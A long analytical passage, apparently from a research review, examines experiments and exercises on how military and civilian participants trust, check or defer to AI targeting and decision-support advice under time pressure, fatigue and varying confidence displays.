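In the six missions where the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final decisions were less accurate than chance. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice in those missions was wrong whenever a participant's initial choice was right, which was about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell about half as much over all 12 missions, because the robot agreed with participants in the other six.

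The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid robot changed people's minds no more often than a projected image of it. Online, people reversed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box. Participants' own uncertainty seems to have mattered more. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

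Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have noticed that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was unreliable. Few people could tell such a robot from a good one after 12 missions without ever seeing the correct answers. If the robot had been right 80 per cent of the time and the participant 72 per cent, they would have disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which is in about 37 per cent of missions. That is four or five out of 12, compared with six for the random robot.

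The participants trusted the robot more than was warranted, but they had little way of knowing that. An officer who never learns whether the trucks on the approved list were launchers has the same problem.

### When AI recommends the strike

Most of the participants so far were civilians, and none used software resembling real targeting systems. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky came closer to real conditions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, they built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

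*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, sets out the basic design. Participants assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. They might defer to the AI because it seems objective, or prefer people because they worry about the AI's limits and who would answer for its mistakes.

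Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when they expected many civilian casualties. Giving them more detail eliminated the gap, though the abstract states only that explanatory features reduced it. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the article's figures, wrote that the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the original gap, which matters for policy because a gap of twenty percentage points would change what an army does, while a gap of two hardly would.

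The influence of civilian harm makes sense if people trust AI slightly less than human officers. Higher expected harm raises the threshold for approval, so a small difference in trust is more likely to change the decision.

The same reader reported from the article's tables that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and that technological literacy was related to how certain people felt about their decision. As described, the first three characteristics predict willingness to strike rather than trust in AI, since someone who wants revenge may approve a target whether a person or an AI nominates it.

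*Black Box Warfare* presents the results as strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. They are good evidence that these personnel did not favour AI over human officers, but they can't show how carefully personnel examined recommendations from either source. Suppose, with invented figures, that personnel approved 85 per cent of the strikes that human officers recommended and 80 per cent of those that AI recommended. They would be averse to AI relative to human officers, but could still be approving too many AI recommendations, depending on how many were sound.

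For the same reason, more detail doesn't always help. A panel of supporting evidence helps the officer approve a lawful strike if the truck really is a launcher, but if the truck carries vegetables and the panel draws on the same faulty data as the label, the officer may approve the strike with more confidence. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. To improve decisions, an explanation would have to expose the software's mistakes as well as support its recommendations, and a higher approval rate doesn't show that it does.

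### Labels that made no measurable difference

An Australian experiment found neither deference nor aversion to AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared with a gun, a camera or a phone, and the trainee could click to shoot. The orders allowed trainees to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

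Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, some of them right and some wrong. Other clips had no labels. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. They also admit that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

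The trainees were not very reliable at judging the clips by eye. In one set of clips, they made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, they imply correct decisions about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera, even in the clearer version of the clips. A correct label therefore had a lot of room to improve decisions, but there is no sign that it did. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test what the trainees would have decided if they had seen only the label.

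### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people judged | What they could check | What the main result compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, with the earlier public survey | Whose aircraft it was | Most features of the aircraft | Cadets with civilians |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Which symbol they had seen | Only their memory | Answers before and after random advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Information on the screen, more of it in one version | AI with human officers as the source |
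| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot a stranger | The stranger, on video | Right labels, wrong labels and none |

The results conflict partly because researchers counted differently. The 58.3 and 67.3 per cent in the drone simulations are shares of disagreements, while the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in the aircraft test are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. A fairer comparison would use shares of disagreements for both. The higher set of switching rates in the aircraft test is 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so if hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed with them, civilians gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements and cadets in about 28 per cent. The lower set of rates gives about 23 and 13 per cent. People still deferred more in the drone simulations,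 but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

Much of the remaining difference in deference between the studies probably comes from whether people could check the advice. In the drone simulations the symbol had gone, so an unsure participant had nothing to consult except the robot. In the aircraft test people could compare a wing or a tail with what they had learned, and in the Australian clips they could look at the stranger's hands. Deference was highest in the drone simulations, lower in the aircraft test and lowest in the Australian clips. The drone simulations also provide some direct evidence, since the participants who felt least sure were the ones who gave way. An officer who sees only "launcher, 0.85" is closer to the position of the drone participants, and having the footage open would bring the officer closer to that of the Australian trainees.

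The Israeli personnel had to decide whether a target justified the expected civilian deaths. Unlike identifying an aircraft, which has a right answer, this decision also requires a moral judgement, and people may accept a machine's help with identification but not with this kind of decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, several participants questioned the robot's moral authority. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice".

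Another possible explanation is that people are reluctant to kill. The Israeli result concerns approval of strikes, so anyone who hesitated over an AI recommendation looked averse to AI. In the drone simulations, participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Caution therefore made them less likely to follow the robot's advice when it favoured an attack. If the Israeli software had recommended sparing a target, the same caution might have looked like trust in AI.

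The drone simulations had no human adviser, so they cannot show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine. Participants might have deferred just as much to a human colleague who guessed. The aircraft test included both human and machine advisers, and young civilians and cadets treated the two about the same.

Only the aircraft test gave military and civilian participants the same task, and the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. The other experiments changed the people and the task together, so they can't show whether soldiers resist AI more than civilians do. To separate the effects of the people and the task, researchers could give serving officers a set of cases in which they vary whether the advice comes from AI or a person, whether it is right, whether it favours a strike, and how much of the evidence the officers can see.

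### What a simulation leaves out

None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often officers approve wrong targets in war. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and most participants seem to have taken the task seriously. But the researchers state that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. No participant had to fear that a launcher they spared would fire on their own side, or that a superior would ask why they had rejected a target.

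Advice in the aircraft test was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate from its software. That may make the participants look more careful than users of reliable software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Ten or twelve rounds are too few to reproduce the case where someone justifiably trusts the software after months of good advice and then misses the one bad nomination.

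People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. Another reader of Schneier on Security raised this about the Israeli experiments, citing the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. A wish to appear sceptical of AI in particular could explain the result, whereas general caution should lower approvals for human and AI sources alike. The project description already mentions the reports from Gaza, so participants may have known that their army faced criticism for trusting software too much.

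The aircraft test could measure only mistakes that people made by following advice. It could not measure the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss something because the software failed to flag it. Officials described this second kind at Central Command, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence.

Participants in these experiments decided alone, while targeting staff work in a chain and follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures instruct personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. They suggest experiments with whole teams. Such a team could include an analyst who nominates a target from an outdated file, a lawyer who sees only the analyst's summary, and a commander who knows that both have approved it. Researchers could then see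 whether anyone checks the original picture.

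## Experiments and exercises on time pressure, workload and fatigue

Whether anyone on a targeting staff opens the original picture depends partly on how long they have. Suppose, with invented figures, that software nominates 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers are always on duty. They have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes of one person's time for each nomination. That is enough to replay the footage of the truck and ask an analyst about it. The time shrinks quickly as the demands on the staff grow:

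| Each row adds to the one above | Minutes each reviewer has per nomination |
|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations, one reviewer for each | 14.4 |
| Nominations double to 2,000 | 7.2 |
| Two reviewers must agree on every nomination | 3.6 |
| Reviewers spend half of every shift on other duties | 1.8 |

At 20 seconds per nomination, the time one officer reported from Gaza, one person can review 180 an hour, and ten people would finish the original 1,000 in 33 minutes. If ten reviewers took only 20 seconds per nomination, a high average workload could not explain it, because the software would have to nominate 43,200 targets a day to leave them so little time for each.

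A daily average can also understate the workload during a surge. If a review takes 12 minutes, ten reviewers can handle 50 nominations an hour, and 1,000 a day is only about 42 an hour. But if half of them arrive within four hours, 125 come in every hour, and 300 are waiting when the surge ends. A target nominated then would wait six hours for a reviewer, and a mobile launcher would probably have left by that time. To avoid a queue, the staff would have to spend less than five minutes on each nomination during the surge, which may also be when the fighting is heaviest.

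### A 30-second limit

The arithmetic shows how much time people have but not how they use it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested civilians on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

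In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone did one puzzle without the AI.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the AI when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
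| Solved the puzzles with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them more likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI. They followed its correct answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time before they could reply. The researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

The result has reached the military debate in a different form. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article about Maven and the Minab strike, reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. That figure does come from the paper, where an analysis of all the experiments together gives an odds ratio of 3.19. But it compares people who followed the AI's wrong answer only with those who rejected it *and* found the right one. The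 paper's percentages imply roughly this split among people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer:

| What they did | Without time pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Gave the right answer | 18% | 6% |
| Gave a different wrong answer | 6% | 14% |

The odds of the first outcome against the second rise from about 4:1 to about 13:1, which is the reported tripling. Almost all of that rise comes from the fall in right answers. The 80 per cent is higher than the 72.3 per cent in the earlier table, possibly because this analysis leaves out people who missed the deadline. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 9.88.

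The difference between the two measures matters for the officer with the truck, because an officer who distrusts the label can reject the nomination without knowing what the truck is, whereas a puzzle-solver who distrusts the AI still has to work out the price of the ball. In the split above, the share of people who rejected a wrong answer fell only from 24 to 20 per cent. If officers behaved the same way, a deadline would do little to increase wrongful approvals, though it might well lead officers to reject more real launchers.

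The high rates of following wrong answers also overstate the AI's influence, because the AI gave the answer that many people would have chosen anyway. An earlier experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 359 people and no time limit, gives a cleaner comparison. Participants without AI got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

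Payment and immediate feedback together made more difference to whether people rejected wrong answers than the deadline did. In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers after consulting it, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Targeting officers presumably have a stronger motive to be right than a 20-cent payment provides, but they seldom get this kind of feedback.

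### Sonar operators after a night without sleep

Fatigue has been tested more directly on military personnel. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied active-duty personnel whose job includes searching sonar images of the sea floor for possible threats. The analysis covered 36 people who stayed awake for more than 24 hours without caffeine. Each searched four sets of images, at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., just after midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. Every set contained five objects of the main type they were looking for.

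In three of the four sessions, software drew a dashed circle around each possible target, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the researchers kept secret but based on those of equipment in service. Each operator worked without the circles in one of the two daytime sessions.

The circles didn't help alert operators find more targets. Operators found 79.4 per cent with the software and 78.7 per cent without it, and false alarms were about as common either way. They took 103 minutes on average with the circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. Operators also had to judge each circle, which may have used up any time the circles saved in searching.

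Then the operators got tired:

| Sessions with the software | Alert | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

The tired operators worked faster, found as many targets and showed no clear change in how often they accepted wrong circles. But they became worse at judging their own work. Their confidence in false alarms rose, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. The ratings still separated right from wrong, though less well, so the calibration of an analyst's stated confidence can change overnight. Commanders use confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object, so a false alarm from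 a tired operator would look more credible than the same mistake made by that operator twelve hours earlier.

Nobody worked without the software at night, so the study does not show that it protected tired operators. Smith and colleagues think the operators' expertise better explains the steady detection rate, since people in their earlier study had also coped without the circles. The session in which operators were most tired was also everyone's fourth, so practice could explain some of the extra speed and perhaps some of the change in confidence. Operators had up to three hours for each session, so the study tested fatigue without a tight deadline.

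### Staff against software in Air Force exercises

In 2025, the US Air Force held three exercises, called DASH ("Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming"), that compared military staffs with AI planning tools. The office that develops the service's future command network led the exercises, and the Air Force Research Laboratory helped run them. Companies and an in-house military team built the software.

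The second exercise, in July, involved choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans.

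The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more favourable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance and says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had many faults.

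In the third exercise, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel faced less familiar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report by Henley, says that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and that the systems could produce plans in under a minute. The staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

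These results need several qualifications. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave many of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress by giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Both sides received about 20 pages of background material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. The 97 per cent figure is for that tool alone, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and neither account explains what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew who had written it.

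The published comparison sets the staff's 48 per cent only against the software's result, so it does not show how pressure affected the staff. That would require a second group solving the same problems without the stress. Some of the staff also lacked relevant experience, including one airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare.

The headline times measure only how fast people or software write plans, and somebody still has to check them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans from the second exercise, the checking would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff had needed to write three of their own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 seconds each, one person would need over 33 hours to look through 6,000. Nobody would look through them all, because a commander needs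 only a few good options, so the software's ranking determines which options anyone checks.

In the second exercise, which comes closer to real use, the Air Force compared staff working alone with staff using the tools. The published figures do not show how many faulty recommendations the staff using the tools caught. The organisers could measure both this and the effect of time by planting known errors and giving some officers two minutes per plan and others ten.

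### Five kinds of pressure

"Operational pressure" covers at least five mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Mechanism | How it can weaken a review | Evidence from military personnel | Evidence from civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to check | The officer decides before opening the footage | DASH staff worked to a deadline, but without an unhurried group for comparison | Tested with puzzles: accuracy fell, acceptance of wrong AI answers did not rise |
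| Divided attention | The officer is dealing with something else when the error is visible | The *Vincennes* inquiry, not an experiment | Not varied in the puzzle experiments |
| Fatigue | The officer judges their own certainty less well | Tested on sonar operators | Not varied in the puzzle experiments |
| Expectation of approval | Rejecting a target seems to need an excuse | Officers' testimony from Gaza, not an experiment | Indirect: rewards for accuracy, with feedback, increased rejections |
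| Cost of delay | The officer accepts weaker evidence because waiting is dangerous | The Patriot inquiry, not an experiment | Inferred from the costs of each mistake, not from the puzzles |

These problems need different remedies. Extra reviewers allow more time for each nomination, but they won't help if they all believe the commander wants every target approved. Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help a captain who has a gun battle on his display. Moving reviewers to a quiet room might help with divided attention but could cut them off from the latest news about the road.

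Unlike the other four, the harm caused by delay can be a good reason to decide quickly, as it would have been for the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. An officer reviewing a parked truck may feel equally hurried when waiting would only lengthen the queue. It would help to tell that officer how long the opportunity to act is likely to last, so that they can decide quickly about a launcher preparing to fire and take longer over a warehouse.

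Time pressure and fatigue can also combine. In the surge described earlier, reviewers have less time per target, and if the surge comes at the end of a night shift, they are also tired. Neither study can show whether the two effects add up or make each other worse, because the tired sonar operators could work at their own pace and the hurried puzzle-solvers had not gone a night without sleep for the experiment.

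### When software frees time for checking

Supporters of these tools reasonably reply that software can relieve the pressure. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third exercise, told Henley that more AI in planning would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The legal scholar Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help protect civilians. But she worries that armed forces adopt them to get through the targeting cycle faster, and that speed and scale then push commanders towards treating proportionality as a calculation. She bases this on legal reasoning, not on measurements of commanders' decisions.

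Both could be right, depending on who gets the saved time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst spends 20 minutes finding and writing up a target and 10 minutes checking it, and that software cuts the first task to 2 minutes:

| Targets the analyst must process | Minutes per target | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | 30 | 28 |
| 2.5 times as many | 12 | 10 |
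| 5 times as many | 6 | 4 |

The same software can nearly triple the time available to check each target or cut it by more than half. Cutting staff reduces that time, just as adding targets does. The comparison between about 20 people using Maven and an earlier cell of more than 2,000 suggests that armed forces may well want to use such software to reduce staff.

Extra time is useful only if the officer also has the footage or a second source to check. The reviewer must know enough to spot the kind of error the software makes. For example, recognizing that a sensor is unsuited to the weather requires knowledge of sensors. The software must also save time after counting the time people spend dealing with its output. The sonar study found no such saving among alert operators.

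A staff could give reviewers enough time to check each target by tying the number of nominations to the number of reviewers. If ten people can properly check 50 targets an hour, the software would pass on the 50 most urgent each hour and hold back the rest. A wrong ranking would sometimes hold back a real launcher, and a commander under attack might reasonably lift the limit. But the commander would then have to decide openly to accept shorter reviews, instead of leaving each officer to shorten them as the queue grew.

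## Experiments and surveys on how operators differ

In several experiments, people responded to confidence figures without making better decisions, and individuals responded very differently. An officer with only a few minutes for each truck will depend more on what is on the screen, and could use such figures to approve the trucks marked 0.95 quickly and save time for those marked 0.60.

### Confidence or reasons

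In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. Software recommended one based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot each vehicle. The students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which choice was right. The software was right 75 per cent of the time.

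About half the students also saw a note that the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, respectively, and made both figures accurate. Every student did half the missions with a basic display and half with one that showed the software's reasoning, including how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. The second display let students see that the software had overlooked the rain.

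| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confidence note | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| With the confidence note | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Basic display | 86% | 72% | 83% |
| Display with reasoning | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The confidence note made almost no difference overall. The reasoning improved students' decisions, and they decided about a second faster with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more correct advice, and students caught hardly any more of the software's mistakes. If targeting officers reacted the same way, they would approve more strikes on real launchers but about as many on vegetable lorries that the software had mistaken for launchers.

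The students did pay attention to the note. When the software was highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of its correct advice, compared with 87 per cent when it was somewhat confident. But they also caught fewer of its mistakes when it was highly confident, 64 per cent compared with 74 per cent. The note changed how willing they were to agree with the software, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

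The students also had little to gain from the software's advice. In practice rounds without it, they chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. They would have been right in about 86.5 per cent of missions if they had always followed high-confidence advice and otherwise relied on their own judgement.

### When a confidence display helps

Other researchers have found that graded alarms help. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did better with a three-level alarm ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with a two-level one. The participants also had to do a second task without automated help. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check may depend more on the grading, and propose testing this. If they are right, a confidence figure is most useful to overloaded officers, but they are also the least able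 to notice when it is wrong.

They give a different explanation for a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice in that study was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent, so pilots did better to reject anything marked low. Some did, and so also rejected some correct advice. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more than half the time.

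A calibrated confidence figure could be more useful to a targeting officer than it was to the students. The students only had to pick the vehicle that was more likely to be better, whereas an officer with an approval threshold of 0.90 should treat a truck with a 0.95 probability of being a launcher differently from one with a 0.60 probability, even though both are probably launchers.

Using an AI's confidence score to refer doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person can resolve them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing users the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because users also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. A truck half hidden under trees, for example, may be as hard for the officer to identify as for the software. The paper also describes research in which hedged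 wording made people accept fewer AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the truck example, the officer could check "four axles and a raised launch rail" against the footage, while a paragraph about the software's methods might only sound convincing.

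### Telling people about false alarms

A display can also describe the system's general record. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, both correct for 83 per cent of images:

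| Setting | Flagged, of 50 images with a mine | Flagged, of 50 without | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% |
| Many false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% |

The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate before each setting and did not tell the other. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the software raised more false alarms, even though each flag was then less reliable. The informed group kept about the same standard for reporting a mine at both settings and trusted the system more, but was no better at distinguishing mines from other objects. The software did not seem to help participants, who got 81 and 82 per cent of images right with it and 84 per cent in a later session without it.

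Read literally, the published instructions show that the informed group was told the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more. This may be an error in the article, but if participants were told this, the wrong information could partly explain their steadiness.

### Stated trust and actual use

If people's answers to a questionnaire predicted how they use software, armed forces could use one to find operators who rely on it too much. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four computer sessions of about five minutes each, the aviators had to simultaneously track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, on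 their own initiative or when prompted. They rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each session.

Neither rating predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and its reliability, which was 90 per cent in some sessions and 70 per cent in others, did not predict it either. Their use depended much more on the task. Over 68 sessions, they chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

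The study is too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. Five minutes is also a short time to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability. And the automation took over tasks, whereas a target-nomination program gives advice that someone must accept or reject.

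Standard trust questionnaires may miss differences that operators notice. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, put 22 Army drone operators through an hour-long simulated mission. Half used a target-identification system that was 90 per cent accurate, and half used one that was 70 per cent accurate. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Yet operators with the better system rated it as more consistent, and agreed more strongly that when unsure they believed the system rather than themselves. These last two findings are weak evidence because each came from a single question put to groups of 11.

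Civilian studies have found mixed results on whether people act on the confidence they report. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who reported more confidence in the AI's recommendations accepted more of them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the system predicted whether they checked the AI's answers. The wording of the question may matter, because "How sure are you of this recommendation?" is closer to the decision than "Do you generally trust automation?"

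Trust ratings can also reflect whether the AI agrees with the person rating it. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 untrained civilians judge an AI's choices in simulated medical triage. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. If officers behave similarly, they may rate a target-nomination program highly partly because it makes the same mistakes they do.

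### Self-confidence, expertise and attitude to risk

People also weigh advice against their opinion of their own ability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, drawn from 27 participants, in which a person disagreed with an AI about the answer to a visual puzzle. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they had been least sure of themselves and 35.9 per cent when they had been most sure.

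That is sensible if people know how accurate their own judgements are. Suppose the 0.85 is calibrated, but an officer watching the footage thinks the truck is just a lorry. If the officer is right about such things 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, there is still a 71 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher. An officer who wrongly believes they are right 95 per cent of the time will put that chance at 23 per cent. Two officers with equal skill, the same footage and the same cost ratio could therefore make opposite decisions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted.

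Expertise may help operators judge each system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force simulation in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four drones at a time in six scenarios. Four of the scenarios included a drone that made errors. Earlier laboratory studies had found that one unreliable device could lower trust in all the others. In this simulation, the faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable drones.

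An officer with that skill could stop relying on one target-nomination program without losing trust in two better ones. But no novices flew the same scenarios, so the result may come more from the simulation than from the pilots' experience. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, warned that this was a single small study. A drone behaving oddly may also be easier to spot than a mislabelled truck. Among the Army aviators, flight hours did not predict task scores.

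The nine-country aircraft survey linked knowledge of AI to reliance on advice, but the later comparison with cadets did not. Risk tolerance ought to matter because it affects the approval threshold, but none of these studies measured each person's risk tolerance and then tested how that person used confidence figures.

### Averages that hide opposite responses

Most of these results are group averages, which can conceal large differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten officers review trucks marked 0.60 and 0.90:

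| | Approve at 0.60 | Approve at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Five officers who take the figure at face value | 40% | 90% |
| Five who once saw the software give decoys its highest scores | 70% | 20% |
| Average of all ten | 55% | 55% |

A truck marked with a confidence of 0.90 would have either a 90 or a 20 per cent chance of approval, depending on which operator was on duty. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this difference and conclude that the confidence figure had no effect.

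Li and Steyvers's estimates show how wide such variation can be. Their average participant would at first have taken an AI's stated confidence of 85 per cent almost at face value. With the same baseline trust, someone one standard deviation more sensitive to stated confidence would read it as 99 per cent, and someone one standard deviation less sensitive would read it as 21 per cent, treating high confidence as a sign that the AI is wrong. If sensitivity is normally distributed, as their model assumes, about a third of people would at first treat high confidence this way to some degree.

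That estimate is uncertain, because the model inferred people's starting points from their answers in a task where they had no useful evidence of their own. Most people also improved with feedback. In the three conditions where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right, fewer than 15 per cent failed to learn the pattern. But a negative response to confidence also appears in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where people departed further from an AI's lie-detection judgements as its stated confidence rose, though individuals differed widely.

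In the vehicle experiment, too, some students in the confidence group were probably much better than others at catching wrong recommendations marked "highly confident". Each student saw only ten of these, so even if all the students had been equally good at catching them, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in their catch rates. The actual standard deviation was 28 points.

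Measuring one person's response requires many cases. If an officer reviews 20 trucks at a given confidence level, chance alone can easily shift their approval rate by 11 percentage points. With 100 trucks, that shift falls to about 5 points, but the test takes five times as long.

### What senior officers say they trust

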